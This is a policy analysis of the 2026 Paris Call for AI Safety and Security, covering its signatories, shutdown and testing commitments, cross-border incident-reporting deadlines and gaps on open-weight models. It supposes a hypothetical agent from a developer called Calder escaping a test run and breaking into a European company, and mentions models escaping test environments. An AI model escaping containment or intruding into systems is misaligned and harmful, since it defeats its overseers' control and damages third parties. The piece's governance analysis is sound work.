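On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Bahrain, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. An early report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the Dutch list does not include India, the UAE or any Chinese developer.

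The Call goes further than the EU AI Act on internal use, at least on paper. Developers that sign it promise to have ways to shut down models under their control "including during training and internal use". If Calder signed, this promise would cover its engineers in Bengaluru and its computers in Abu Dhabi. Signatories also promise to work on common tests and publish results in a standard format, which would let a small institute such as India's use tests it could not afford to develop.

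Faster sharing of information could help too. Suppose one of Calder's agents escaped from a test run by the Bengaluru office and broke into a European company. Calder could face four deadlines for the same event:

| Where Calder reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| India, under its general cybersecurity rules | 6 hours |
| New York, if the RAISE Act applies | 72 hours |
| EU, under the code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
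| California | 15 days |

India has no binding safety law for frontier models, but it could have the shortest deadline. A shared system would let officials in one country warn the others at once. So far, the signatories have agreed only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for this.

The Call has no penalties, deadlines or common limit on acceptable risk. Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and must follow the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In a country with no such standards, that promise adds very little. The Call also mentions the danger that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but does not require a developer to withhold a model that would be dangerous without those safeguards.

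The missing signatures matter most for open-weight models. Even if every signatory kept its most dangerous models private, a developer outside the agreement could publish the weights of a similar one a few months later. A binding agreement between the United States and China could address this if it set a common test for dangerous abilities and gave inspectors access to models before release. Both governments would have to trust foreign inspectors with commercial and military secrets. They could start with an easier step, such as a duty to warn each other when a model escapes its test environment.
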